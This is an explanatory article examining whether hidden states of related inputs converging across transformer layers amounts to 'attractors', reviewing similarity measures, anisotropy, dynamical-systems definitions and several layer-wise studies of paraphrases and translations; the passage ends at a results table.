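# Convergence of Related Inputs Across Transformer Layers and the Attractor Interpretation

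## Hidden states, similarity and what counts as an attractor

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and revises those vectors in a fixed series of steps called layers. When two texts have related meanings, their vectors often become more alike in the middle or later layers. Researchers have reported this for groups such as translations of the same sentence and names of animals.

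Several papers from 2025 and 2026 describe such behaviour using the term "attractor", which comes from dynamical systems. For instance, *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (Pandey, Singh and Mahdid, 2026) describes related prompts as converging toward "attractor-like" regions. An attractor is, roughly, where a process ends up from many different starting points, as a marble released anywhere on the side of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. If groups of related inputs had attractors inside a language model, small disturbances to a vector would die out during the computation, and a meaning would correspond to a stable region. That is a much stronger claim than that the vectors are similar, and whether the similarity supports it depends on what one measures and how strictly one defines "attractor".

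### The residual stream

Most of the models in this literature are decoder transformers, which predict each next token from the tokens before it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the design as an embedding (the starting vector for each token), a series of blocks, and an unembedding that turns the last vector into scores for the next token. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

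h(ℓ + 1) = h(ℓ) + attention update + feed-forward update

The running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token after layer ℓ is that token's hidden state, h(ℓ). Elhage and colleagues point out that information a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it.

Let x and y be the hidden states of two inputs, and let F(x) and F(y) be the updates a layer adds to them. After the layer, the difference between the hidden states is (x − y) + (F(x) − F(y)). If both inputs receive the same update, this difference stays the same. The hidden states therefore converge only if the updates differ in a way that cancels part of the original difference.

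### One vector per input

A prompt of n tokens has n hidden states after every layer, so comparing prompts of different lengths requires reducing each prompt to a single vector. One option is to use the last token's hidden state, since in a decoder only that state can depend on the whole prompt, and the next prediction is computed from it. The other common option is mean pooling, which averages all n hidden states. Pandey and colleagues prefer the average because it is less sensitive to position-specific effects and works for prompts of varying length, but for single-word concepts such as "cat" they use the state at the final content token.

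The choice of vector can change the similarity score a lot. Mamba, a non-transformer language model that carries a compressed state from token to token, provides an extreme example. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compares ten sentences on unrelated topics, from cats to quantum mechanics, using a scale where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity between sentences was 0.9999 using the model's final state and 0.453 using mean pooling. These figures may not apply to transformers, but the gap between them is a reason to state which vector a similarity score describes.

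### Cosine, distance and anisotropy

The usual score is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed, and it ignores length altogether. Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance ‖x − y‖, depends on both length and direction. A third measure combines them: scale both vectors to length 1 and then take the straight-line distance. For unit vectors u and v,

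‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 u·v = 2 − 2 cos,

so the distance is √(2(1 − cos)). It runs from 0 to 2 and always ranks pairs in the same order as cosine does. The scale is different, though. A cosine of 0.99 corresponds to a distance of 0.14, and a cosine of 0.9999 to a distance of 0.014. Two scores that both round to "almost identical" can therefore conceal a tenfold difference in distance.

Cosine similarity can rise sharply while the unscaled Euclidean distance between two vectors stays the same. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, with cosine 0 and distance 1.41. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11). The cosine rises to 0.995, and the distance after scaling both vectors to unit length falls to 0.095, but the unscaled distance is still 1.41. Both vectors have shifted by the same amount, so they are no closer together, but they are now far enough from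 the origin to point in nearly the same direction.

Something like this happens in trained language models, where hidden states point in similar directions whatever the input. This is called anisotropy. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured it as the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of randomly chosen words, which would be 0 if directions were evenly spread. In GPT-2, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in the last layer.

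A raw cosine score is hard to interpret under those conditions. Ethayarajh gives the example of a word whose uses in different sentences have an average cosine similarity of 0.95. If random words in that layer average 0.99, the uses of this word are less similar to each other than randomly chosen words are, despite the high score. He corrected for this by computing the random-pair average separately for each layer and subtracting it from the raw score.

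Newer models still have this problem. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) studied 21 models in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. In the six they present as representative, the mean cosine similarity of random hidden states ranges from 0.86 (BLOOM-560M) to 0.99 (Qwen3-8B, among others). Similarity also varies within a model family. For the tokens of one test sentence, *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (2022) found cosine similarities above 0.90 in the two smaller versions of GPT-2 but evenly spread directions in the two larger ones. A baseline from one model therefore cannot be used for another.

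Researchers agree less on where anisotropy comes from. Holmström and colleagues cite an argument that much of it is a common shift, as in the (10, 10) example, and that subtracting the mean vector removes this shift. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) traces anisotropy to a few coordinates. In one layer, a single coordinate out of 768 supplied 88 percent of the average cosine. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cautions against treating anisotropy purely as a defect, since it may be inherent to self-attention and may reflect a useful reduction to fewer dimensions.

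### Attractors, basins and contraction

A dynamical system consists of a state and a rule that determines how the state changes. *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain* (Khona and Fiete, 2021), a neuroscience review, defines an attractor as the smallest set of states to which all nearby states eventually flow. A state on the attractor must also stay on it as the rule is applied. The starting states that lead to the attractor form its basin of attraction. The simplest attractor is a single stable fixed point, a state that the rule leaves unchanged, but an attractor can also be a cycle or a more complicated shape.

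The rule x → 0.5x + 1 is a simple example of all of this. Starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25, and starting from −6, it gives −2, 0, 1, 1.5, with both sequences approaching 2. The number 2 is a fixed point because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2, and its basin is the whole number line. The rule is also a contraction because it halves the distance between any two numbers at each step.

A rule that contracts everywhere like this leads every starting point to the same place, but under the attractor interpretation of language models, animals and vehicles should end up in different regions. That requires a rule that brings some states together and drives others apart, as x → 1.5x − 0.5x³ does. Applied repeatedly, it leads from 0.1 or 0.5 to 1, and from −0.1 to −1. The point 0 between the two basins is also a fixed point, but it is unstable, so even a tiny displacement sends the state away from it. Several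 attractors can therefore coexist with strong expansion at the boundaries between them, and finding that a layer expands some distances does not by itself rule out attractors.

### Why a stack of layers fits the definition badly

The definition of an attractor assumes that the same rule applies at every step, indefinitely. In a standard transformer, each layer has its own weights, so the rule changes at every step. For this reason, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, call a token's passage through the layers non-autonomous. The process also ends after a few steps, 12 layers in GPT-2 Small and 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so it has no long-run behavior for the definition to describe.

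The rule itself can also change from step to step. If the constant in the first example is 1, then 5, then −3, the starts 0 and 8 become 1 and 5, then 5.5 and 7.5, then −0.25 and 0.75. The gap shrinks from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1, exactly as fast as before, but the two values no longer approach a fixed number. They get closer to each other while both keep moving, and a state that was typical after one step need not be typical after the next.

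The mathematical theory of systems with changing rules helps only partly here. Adding time, or in this case the layer number, to the state as an extra coordinate makes the rule fixed but doesn't solve the problem. *Limitations of the asymptotic approach to dynamics* (2018) calls the belief that it does a severe misconception, because every solution of the enlarged system runs off to infinity along the new coordinate. The pullback attractor is a more serious alternative. *Asymptotic behaviour of dynamical systems with plastic self-organising vector fields* (2018) explains it as a family of sets A(t), one for each moment, found by moving the starting time further and further into the past. Moving the start back is equivalent to moving the end forward only when the rule is fixed, and *Attractors. Then and now* (2022) names the lack of forward attraction as a key drawback of the pullback theory.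 Neither limit exists in a transformer, because the computation starts at the embedding and ends at the last layer.

The state of a dynamical system has to contain enough information to determine the next state. In a transformer, that state is the whole array of hidden states for all tokens. Most studies plot single vectors that summarize this array, such as the mean-pooled vector or the last token's hidden state. A mean-pooled vector doesn't determine what comes next, because many different sets of token vectors have the same average and the next layer treats them differently. The last token's hidden state is also insufficient, since attention draws on the earlier tokens too. The summaries of two inputs can therefore get closer across layers even if their full arrays do not.

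Some weaker notions still make sense over a limited number of steps. One is finite-time contraction, which means that the distance between two states shrinks over a given stretch, say from layer 5 to layer 20. The standard tool for small gaps is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the average logarithm of the factor by which a gap grows per step, usually in the direction of greatest stretching. A negative value means the gap shrinks. For x → 0.5x + 1, the exponent is the logarithm of one half, about −0.69. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) notes that the exponent is widely used for non-autonomous systems such as complex fluid flows, where a full analysis is infeasible.

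The other notion is return to a reference path. To test for it, a researcher runs the model on a prompt and records the hidden state after each layer, then runs it again, displaces the state partway through, and checks whether the later states move back toward the recorded ones. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) uses "attractor-like" in this sense, for states that return to the average path after the experimenters displace them. In the example above, a disturbed run approaches the undisturbed one despite the changing constants, even though neither settles.

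Both notions need a common measure of distance across layers, and there is no obvious one. Suppose each layer doubles the distance between any two states. If we then divide all coordinates after layer ℓ by 3 to the power ℓ, the same distances shrink by a third per layer. A finding that distance shrank is therefore incomplete unless it states the measure. Scaling every vector to unit length also changes the measure from layer to layer, but it is often sensible because the length of the residual stream can grow with depth. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), which measures stretching in the Pythia family of open models, reports its per-layer figures relative to that growth.

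### Four claims of different strength

In work on transformers the word "attractor" has come to cover at least four claims, each with its own test.

1. Related inputs separate from unrelated ones. The test needs the average distance among related inputs (within-group distance) and the average distance from them to unrelated inputs (between-group distance) at each layer, along with the same calculation for randomly assigned groups.

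2. Related inputs move closer together. Here the within-group distance has to fall from one layer to a later one, on a stated measure. Unrelated inputs need the same measurement, because a rise in anisotropy brings all unit-length vectors closer, whatever they mean.

3. Displaced states return. This takes an intervention. The experimenter adds a displacement of known size to a hidden state, lets the remaining layers run, and checks whether the distance to the undisturbed run ends up smaller than the displacement. Several sizes and directions are necessary, since a layer can shrink gaps in one direction and stretch them in another.

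4. A state persists when the same map acts on it again. The test applies one map many times and checks that the state stops changing, or settles into a cycle, and that nearby starts arrive at the same place. An ordinary transformer never does this to its hidden states; only a model that repeats its layers does, or an artificial setup that feeds a layer its own output.

Separation between groups can be mistaken for convergence within them. Suppose the average distance among animal names grows from 1.0 to 1.1 over the layers, while their average distance to vehicle names grows from 1.0 to 1.6. The two groups have become much easier to tell apart, even though the animals have moved away from one another. A measure that subtracts the first average from the second rises from 0 to 0.5, just as it would if the animals had drawn together.

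The claims are listed by how much of the definition of an attractor each would satisfy if true, but the later claims do not imply the earlier ones. For example, if all inputs collapsed toward one point, related inputs would move closer together without separating from the rest. An attractor in the full sense needs both persistence and return. A marble balanced on top of an upturned bowl persists because it stays where it is, but it does not return after a push.

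### The tests neuroscientists use

Neuroscientists have faced a similar problem for decades, since they too see population activity gather in a small part of the space open to it and want to know why. Their models of memory include networks with several stable states, such as Hopfield networks. Khona and Fiete list three fundamental predictions. The system's states should lie at or near a set of much lower dimension than the full space. After a perturbation they should flow back to it quickly. And the set should stay the same over time and across conditions, including after the removal of tuned input, meaning input that favours some of the candidate states over others. (They add a prediction specific to circuits that integrate a signal, and supporting evidence from anatomy.)

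The best-known success of attractor models in neuroscience is the head-direction system of rodents, an internal compass. The joint activity of several thousand neurons lies on a one-dimensional ring, and it returns to the ring after natural deviations. The ring is the same during REM sleep, when the animal is not turning its head and cannot see landmarks. Another example is the circuit that holds the eyes still. Its activity persists in the dark after the command to move the eyes has ended.

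Khona and Fiete warn that the first two predictions are necessary but not sufficient, which is the important point for transformers. If the inputs vary in only a few ways, the states will too, whatever the circuit does. A plain feedforward projection, with no loops, can also place its outputs in a low-dimensional set and rapidly erase perturbations. For example, a map that keeps two coordinates and discards the rest puts every output on a plane and removes any disturbance in the discarded coordinates after one step, but nothing holds the output in place once the input stops. The review regards the persistence and invariance of the states as the indispensable test.

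A transformer's pass through its layers is feedforward in this sense. The input also remains available throughout, because the original embedding stays in the residual stream unless a layer cancels it, and attention goes back to the prompt's tokens in every layer. A well-trained feedforward network could therefore cluster related inputs, and even recover from a displacement, without any attractor. This means that an experiment on an ordinary forward pass cannot meet the neuroscience standard. Such recovery may still be important, since Khona and Fiete grant that a few feedforward steps can correct errors and retrieve a stored memory from a partial cue.

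### Across layers and across generated text

Some of the confusion comes from a second process in the same models, text generation. The model runs all its layers to produce one token, appends the token to the text, and runs all its layers again. Jaca and colleagues distinguish a vertical trajectory, which follows one token through the layers of a single forward pass, from a horizontal trajectory, which stays at one layer and follows the newest token from one generation step to the next.

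The word "attractor" fits the horizontal kind better, because every generation step uses the same weights and the number of steps has no small fixed limit, although the growing context and the random choice of tokens still complicate the use of the term. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) posits one basin for correct answers and one for hallucinated ones, and defines both through a map that represents a full generation step, including the feedback of the chosen token. Its evidence is that interventions turned correct runs into hallucinated ones in 58 to 67 percent of cases at every step, while interventions in the other direction succeeded in at most 29.2 percent at any step.

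*Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) studied a longer loop, in which models paraphrased a text, then paraphrased the paraphrase, and so on. The models soon settled into short cycles instead of producing an ever-wider range of wordings. Changing the model, prompt or sampling temperature, or slightly perturbing the text, did not break the cycles. This is close to the return and persistence that the definition requires, but for whole texts under repeated rewriting. People also speak of attractors when long conversations drift toward the same few topics. Neither pattern implies that there are attractors across layers, because a model could alternate between two paraphrases indefinitely while the layers that produce them push nearby hidden states apart.

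## How the similarity of related inputs changes with depth

If related inputs have attractors inside a language model, their hidden states should grow more alike through the layers and then stay alike. In nearly all published layer-by-layer profiles for paraphrases, translations and questions on the same subject, similarity rises over the early layers, but the profiles differ near the final layer.

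### Paraphrases

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They collected about 2,000 English sentences of six to ten words and had ChatGPT paraphrase each one with a different sentence structure. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" became "The rules must be followed with care". They discarded pairs that shared too many words. To get one vector per sentence, they either averaged the hidden states of the last three tokens or joined them end to end.

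Their score does not compare a sentence with its own paraphrase. It compares neighbourhoods. Suppose sentence j is the nearest neighbour of sentence i among the originals. Among the paraphrases, the paraphrase of j may also be the nearest to the paraphrase of i, or it may be only the tenth or the thousandth nearest. That position is its rank. Acevedo and colleagues find the rank for every sentence, repeat the procedure starting from the paraphrases, and compute

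similarity = 1 − (sum of ranks in one direction + sum of ranks in the other) / N²,

where N is the number of sentences. If the nearest neighbours coincide, every rank is 1 and the score is almost 1. If the two sets have nothing to do with each other, the ranks average about N/2 and the score is about 0. With 2,000 sentences, an average rank of 100 in both directions gives 0.9.

In DeepSeek-V3, the score for paraphrases is low in the early layers, rises to high values in the middle ones, and falls clearly only at the last layer. When the researchers shuffled which sentences were paired, the score was about 0 at every layer, so the high middle values depend on shared meaning. Sentences with the same grammar but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush", scored above 0.7 at all depths with the joined vectors, so similarity of form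 is present from the first layers, before similarity of meaning appears.

In Gemma3-12b, a smaller model, the paraphrase score peaked much earlier and then dropped to its lowest value in the network. Qwen2-7b had no such drop.

The neighbourhood score has a limitation that matters for the attractor claim. Imagine that every paraphrase vector moves by the same amount in the same direction. Neighbours among the paraphrases stay neighbours, so the score does not change, even if each paraphrase is now further from its original. A high score means that the model arranges the paraphrases much as it arranges the originals. It does not establish that a sentence and its paraphrase have moved closer together. (The protection against common shifts is also incomplete, because the researchers scale vectors to unit length before ranking them, and a shift before that step can alter some ranks.)

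They ran one direct comparison, computing the cosine between each sentence and every paraphrase after subtracting the average vector of each set. At the best layer, the correct paraphrase was among the top three 85 percent of the time. This is good evidence that paraphrases separate from unrelated sentences, at least at that layer.

### Removing the shared direction

Acevedo and colleagues also tried to isolate what paraphrases have in common. They translated each original sentence into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish, and averaged the six vectors to get T, which they call the semantic centroid. Differences in words and grammar between the languages should largely cancel, leaving what the translations share. The average excludes both the English original and its paraphrase.

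The next step, which they call ablation, removes the part of a sentence vector X that lies along T:

X − (X·T / ‖T‖²) T

If X is (3, 4) and T is (2, 0), their dot product is 6 and ‖T‖² is 4. The formula therefore subtracts 1.5 × (2, 0) = (3, 0) from X, leaving (0, 4), which is perpendicular to T.

Removing the matching centroid from both members of each pair strongly reduced the paraphrase score, mostly in the central layers, where it had been highest. Removing the centroid of another, randomly chosen sentence reduced it less. In the top-three test, the best result across layers fell from 0.85 to 0.66 with the matching centroid, but only to 0.83 with a random one. The result fell from 0.91 to 0.66 for Qwen2-7b and from 0.55 to 0.42 for Gemma3-12b.

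Paraphrases therefore share a component, but a single direction per sentence captures only part of it and misses a good deal. The model can still match two thirds of the sentences after that direction is removed. The semantic centroid and a similar centroid for grammar together account for at most about 40 percent of the squared length of the vectors in the central layers. The shared component also seems to develop during training. In Pythia-6.9b, whose developers released checkpoints from the whole training run, it built up gradually in the central layers, well after the grammatical component.

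The ablation experiment did not test whether displaced states return. The researchers altered recorded vectors and compared them with one another, but they did not put the altered vectors back into the model and run the remaining layers to see whether those layers would restore the missing component.

### Translations

Translations are a harder case than paraphrases because the two inputs may share no tokens. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) used questions in English, Japanese, Dutch, Italian and Korean, and represented each one by its final token's hidden state. At each layer, they compared the average cosine similarity of translated pairs with a baseline, the average for pairs of an English sentence and an unrelated sentence in the other language. Both sets of pairs combine the same two languages, so the gap between the averages reflects meaning.

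In LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-7B and Aya expanse-8B, which each have 32 layers, the gap is small in the first layers, widest in the middle ones and small again in the last. Tezuka and Inoue also list the five nearest English sentences to each English sentence, make the same list for its translation in the other language, and count the entries the two lists share. This overlap follows the same pattern, peaking in the middle layers.

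Some languages converge more than others. In a two-dimensional projection, Dutch and Italian stay close to English through all the layers, while Japanese and Korean remain somewhat separate from the other languages, even in the middle layers.

Tezuka and Inoue then looked for the cause. They scored each feed-forward neuron by how far its contribution moves a hidden state toward the average of the English and non-English states at that layer. Switching off the top 1,000, about 0.2 percent of all neurons, sharply reduced the gap between translated and mismatched pairs. Switching off 1,000 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The test sentences differed from those used for scoring, which makes the result more convincing. The experiment suggests that much of the convergence comes from a small set of learned updates that partly cancel the difference between languages.

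The point around which translations in different languages gather also moves from layer to layer. Tezuka and Inoue followed the average English hidden state from layer 1 to layer 10 and found that its path was far from straight, so they recomputed the target point at every layer.

### One profile in numbers

Most of these studies publish their profiles as curves. Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, also give all 32 values for one case, the average cosine similarity between English and Chinese versions of logic problems in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They too use the final token. Counting layers from 0, as they do, some of the values are:

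| Layer | 0 | 2 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 23 | 27 | 30 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.582 | 0.745 | 0.781 | 0.851 | 0.811 | 0.813 | 0.677 | 0.515 | 0.357 |

The similarity between translations peaks at layer 12, about 40 percent of the way through the model. With all vectors scaled to unit length, the root-mean-square distance between translations falls from 0.91 at layer 0 to 0.55 at layer 12, then rises past its starting value to 1.13 at layer 31.

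Shao and colleagues also measured the similarity between different questions in the same language. It falls over the early layers and rises again toward the end, the opposite of the pattern for translations. A general rise in similarity therefore cannot explain why the translations converge early on. The researchers report the same opposing trends in Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and across four datasets and translations into four languages, although the values in the first layers vary.

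The comparison has two weaknesses. The unrelated pairs share a language and the translated pairs don't, so the two groups differ in more than meaning. Tezuka and Inoue's mismatched pairs avoid this problem. Shao and colleagues also placed the answer options before the question, which they say made the similarity "more pronounced", so the size of the effect depends on the prompt format, though its shape may not.

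They use the similarity profile to divide the model into three stages, which they call conceptualization, reasoning and textualization. The boundaries between these stages are less certain than the profile. They place the first boundary where the profile's curvature first changes sign. For Llama this is layer 2, although similarity keeps rising for another ten layers.

Shao and colleagues call layers 20 to 29 "idle" on these problems because the hidden state after each layer has a cosine above 0.94 with the state before it. Over the same ten layers, the English–Chinese similarity falls from 0.788 to 0.629, so high similarity between consecutive layers does not show that the states have settled. A cosine of 0.95 allows a turn of about 18 degrees per layer, and several small turns can add up to a large one.

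### Why translations diverge near the output

*LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) uses mean pooling to compare English exam questions with their Spanish, French, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi versions. In Bloom-7.1B, the cosine similarity rises quickly and stays between 0.97 and 0.99 through the middle layers. Between layers 24 and 30, it falls to 0.36 for English–Arabic and 0.42 for English–Hindi. The plateau is much longer in Qwen-3-32B, lasting from layer 6 to layer 55. Over these layers, the similarity is near 0.99 for English–Spanish and English–French, between 0.95 and 0.97 for English–Arabic and English–Japanese, and just under 0.9 for English–Hindi. After layer 55, the languages diverge only slightly.

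The high values alone mean little because the curves contain only translated pairs. Holmström and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.99 between random hidden states in Qwen3-8B, a smaller model of the same family. A plateau at 0.97 could therefore reflect shared meaning, or almost any two prompts could be that similar. The steep fall in Bloom is more informative, since the hidden states for Arabic and Hindi clearly end up pointing in different directions from those for English.

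The usual explanation for the late fall is that the model has to produce its next token in a particular language. Consistent with this, Tamo and colleagues fine-tuned only the last two layers of Qwen-3-32B and raised the share of answers in the intended language from 8 to over 99 percent on exam questions with English instructions. The final layers can evidently control the output language. The same explanation may also account for why Qwen diverges so little before fine-tuning. It often answers in English whatever the language of the question, in which case Hindi prompts need not move as far from English ones.

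Paraphrases within one language have no such reason to diverge, and their similarity in DeepSeek-V3 lasts almost to the end. But this explanation is incomplete, because Acevedo and colleagues found that translations in DeepSeek-V3 follow nearly the same profile as paraphrases, with slightly higher scores.

Part of the difference probably comes from the measures. If all Chinese prompts move away from the English ones together, the cosine between translations falls, but each Chinese prompt can keep the same neighbours, so a neighbourhood score can stay high. Tezuka and Inoue's neighbour overlap does fall in the late layers, but it is a much stricter test. If every sentence's nearest neighbour slipped to rank 20 among 2,000, the score used for DeepSeek-V3 would still be 0.98, while an overlap of the five nearest neighbours could drop to zero. The models also differ, as do the tokens the vectors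 are taken from, so nobody can yet say how much each factor contributes.

### Shared subjects and density peaks

Earlier studies of neighbourhoods looked at broader relations, such as whether inputs belong to the same class. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, examined transformers trained on proteins and images. Across the layers, the data first spread over more dimensions and then contracted to fewer. Neighbours reflected the meaningful categories best in intermediate layers, after the expansion, rather than at the output.

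*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo et al., 2024) examines how language models represent exam questions by locating density peaks, places where hidden states are more crowded than in their surroundings. When the prompt included worked examples, questions clustered by subject in the first half of the network, and the peaks became less distinct in the second half. After fine-tuning, the clusters in the second half corresponded more closely to the answers. The inputs that count as related therefore change with depth, so two history questions with different answers may be close in one layer and far apart in another.

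A density peak on a map shows where states are crowded at one layer. It can look much like an attractor even when the states are close together only because the inputs were similar to begin with.

More recently, Tezuka and Inoue counted how many directions are needed to account for 95 percent of the variation in each language's hidden states. The number is low in the first and last few layers, especially for Japanese and Korean, and relatively high in the middle. So translations are most alike in the layers where each language's sentences are spread over many directions. This is evidence against all inputs collapsing toward a few points, although each meaning could still have a small region of its own.

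### Same meaning against changed meaning

Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, looked for directions in which hidden states change little when the wording changes but a lot when the meaning does. They included the second condition because a model that ignored its input would be perfectly stable under paraphrase. They built 1,400 groups of sentences, each with one anchor, 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning. For the anchor "What is the official language of France?", the sentences with a different meaning include questions about the national currency of France and the longest river in South America. They ran nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters and used the final token's hidden state.

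For each variant, they subtract the anchor's vector from the variant's. The differences for the paraphrases go into a matrix S_p and those for the changed meanings into a matrix S_c. Each matrix is the average of the products ΔΔᵀ, where Δ is a difference vector. For a direction v of unit length, vᵀS_p v is then the average squared movement along v under paraphrase. The method looks for directions in which the ratio

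λ = (vᵀS_c v) / (vᵀS_p v)

is as large as possible. Mathematically this is a generalized eigenvalue problem, S_c v = λ S_p v. Suppose that along one direction the average squared movement is 8 for changed meanings and 4 for paraphrases, and along another it is 5 and 0.5. The ratios are 2 and 10, so the method prefers the second direction, even though a change of meaning moves the state less along it.

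Their published profile comes from a single group in a Llama model. The largest values of λ generally increase with depth, and the researchers place the strongest separation in the middle-to-late layers. This is the clearest support so far for the word "late", but λ is a ratio. In the direction with movements of 5 and 0.5, λ is 10. If a later layer turns these movements into 20 and 1, λ doubles to 20 even though the paraphrases move further from the anchor. A rising λ is therefore evidence of separation, but not of convergence among paraphrases.

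A rise in λ can also have a technical cause. The fitting uses only half of each group, or ten paraphrases, while a hidden state has thousands of coordinates. In most directions the paraphrases therefore show no movement, and λ would be infinite or undefined. Dasgupta and colleagues prevent this by adding a small constant ε to the denominator, so in those directions λ is the movement under changed meaning divided by ε. If ε is the same in every layer, λ will rise whenever the hidden states get longer, even if their arrangement stays the same. When the researchers select layers for later experiments, they divide each λ by the layer's total to guard against a bias toward deep layers, but the published profile uses the raw values.

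In the same study, they tested whether these directions influence the output. They replaced the part of an anchor's hidden state that lies along the selected directions with the corresponding part from another sentence, the donor, then ran the remaining layers. They measured the change in next-token probabilities as a KL divergence, which is 0 if nothing changes. The divergence was between 0.03 and 0.05, depending on the model, when the donor was a paraphrase, between 0.34 and 0.43 when it was a sentence from the same group with a changed meaning, and about 0.98 when it came from another group. The donor sentences had not been used to find the directions.

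The selected directions clearly carry information that the model uses. However, the method picks directions along which paraphrases hardly differ, so swapping one paraphrase for another there barely moves the state. The small effect of paraphrase donors is therefore not evidence that later layers correct a displacement. Replacing the rest of the vector with that of a paraphrase changed the output more, with a KL divergence of 0.12 to 0.15. Donors with a changed meaning had about the same effect there, between 0.11 and 0.14. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that this remainder probably mixes differences in wording with leftover meaning.

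### Whether "middle and late" is accurate

The profiles line up as follows.

| Related inputs and model | Measure | Highest | Near the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, DeepSeek-V3 (Acevedo and colleagues) | Neighbour ranks | Central layers | Clear fall only at the last layer |
| Paraphrases, Gemma3-12b (Acevedo and colleagues) | Neighbour ranks | Much earlier than in DeepSeek-V3 | Lowest point comes after the peak |
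| Translations, three 32-layer models (Tezuka and Inoue) | Cosine gap, shared neighbours | Middle layers | Small |
| English–Chinese, Llama-3-8B-Instruct (Shao and colleagues) | Cosine | Layer 12 of 0–31 | Falls below its starting value |
| English and five languages, Bloom-7.1B (Tamo and colleagues) | Cosine | Middle plateau | Sharp fall for Arabic and Hindi |
| English and five languages, Qwen-3-32B (Tamo and colleagues) | Cosine | Layers 6–55 | Slight fall |
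| Same and changed meaning, one Llama example (Dasgupta and colleagues) | Ratio λ | Middle to late layers | Generally still high |

Most of these profiles are highest in the middle layers, and fewer are highest in the late layers. Direct similarity between translations falls before the output in every model here, slightly in Qwen-3-32B and substantially in Llama and Bloom. Paraphrase similarity lasts longer in DeepSeek-V3, but it also drops at the last layer. The one profile that is higher in the later layers uses a ratio, which can keep rising after the related inputs have stopped converging. A study that samples only a few depths, or averages over the second half of a network, could easily miss the decline.

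The early part of these profiles supports the two weaker claims behind the word "attractor". Tezuka and Inoue's baseline shows that translations separate from unrelated sentences. In the profiles from Shao and colleagues, translations also move closer together, while unrelated questions move apart.

The late decline in similarity is a problem for the simplest version of the attractor interpretation, in which inputs with the same meaning enter that meaning's region and stay there. English and Chinese versions of a problem are closest at layer 12 and move apart over the next 19 layers. A more modest version, in which attraction holds only over a limited range of depths, could still be true. Early layers might draw nearby states together and later layers spread them out. The profiles can't show whether even this happens, because they compare the paths of different inputs and don't track how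 one input's path changes when its state is perturbed.

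## The convergence index and the study behind the attractor claim

In a June 2026 paper, Pandey and colleagues also compare inputs layer by layer, but they draw a stronger conclusion, that related prompts converge into "attractor-like basins" in the middle-to-late layers. They treat a forward pass as a path through the space of hidden states, with one step per layer, and measure several properties of the path, including its length, how sharply it bends and how much the hidden state changes from one layer to the next. Their main evidence for the attractor claim is a score they call the convergence index.

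### How the index works

For a category such as animals, the index after layer ℓ is

CI(ℓ) = D_between(ℓ) − D_within(ℓ)

D_between and D_within are the between-group and within-group distances. If animals are on average 0.5 from each other and 0.9 from other words, the index is 0.4. It is 0 if animals are no closer to each other than to other words.

Pandey and colleagues define the distances on the raw hidden states but report values for vectors scaled to length 1. This scaling keeps the index between −2 and 2 and allows comparison between models whose hidden states have very different lengths.

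A change in either average can raise the index, so readers would need a separate curve for each to tell whether the animals had moved closer together. The published results give only the difference between the two averages.

### Thirty words in three models

The three models, all small decoders, are GPT-2 Small (12 layers), TinyLlama-1.1B (22 layers) and Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers). The 150 prompts form five families of 30: words from three categories, variations on a phrase ("a cat", "the cat", "a large gray cat"), analogies, short chains of reasoning, and sentences with ambiguous words. All the published CI values come from the first family, which has ten animals, ten vehicles and ten emotions, such as "dolphin", "ferry" and "grief".

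"Related" therefore means something looser here than it does for paraphrases or translations. A cat and a dolphin belong to the same category, but a model that let their hidden states merge could not sensibly continue a text about either. The variations on "cat" come closer to a shared meaning, and Pandey and colleagues give no CI for them. (They use that family mainly for another finding, that the paths of reasoning prompts bend more, by 0.71 to 0.83 radians on average against 0.27 to 0.31. Since the reasoning prompts are also much longer, it is unclear how much of this comes from their difficulty.)

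The peak values for each category, with the layer where the peak occurs in brackets, are:

| Model | Animals | Vehicles | Emotions | Overall | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (12 layers) | 0.43 (9) | 0.38 (9) | 0.41 (10) | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B (22 layers) | 0.61 (18) | 0.55 (17) | 0.57 (19) | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (28 layers) | 0.55 (24) | 0.50 (23) | 0.53 (24) | 0.53 | 0.02 |

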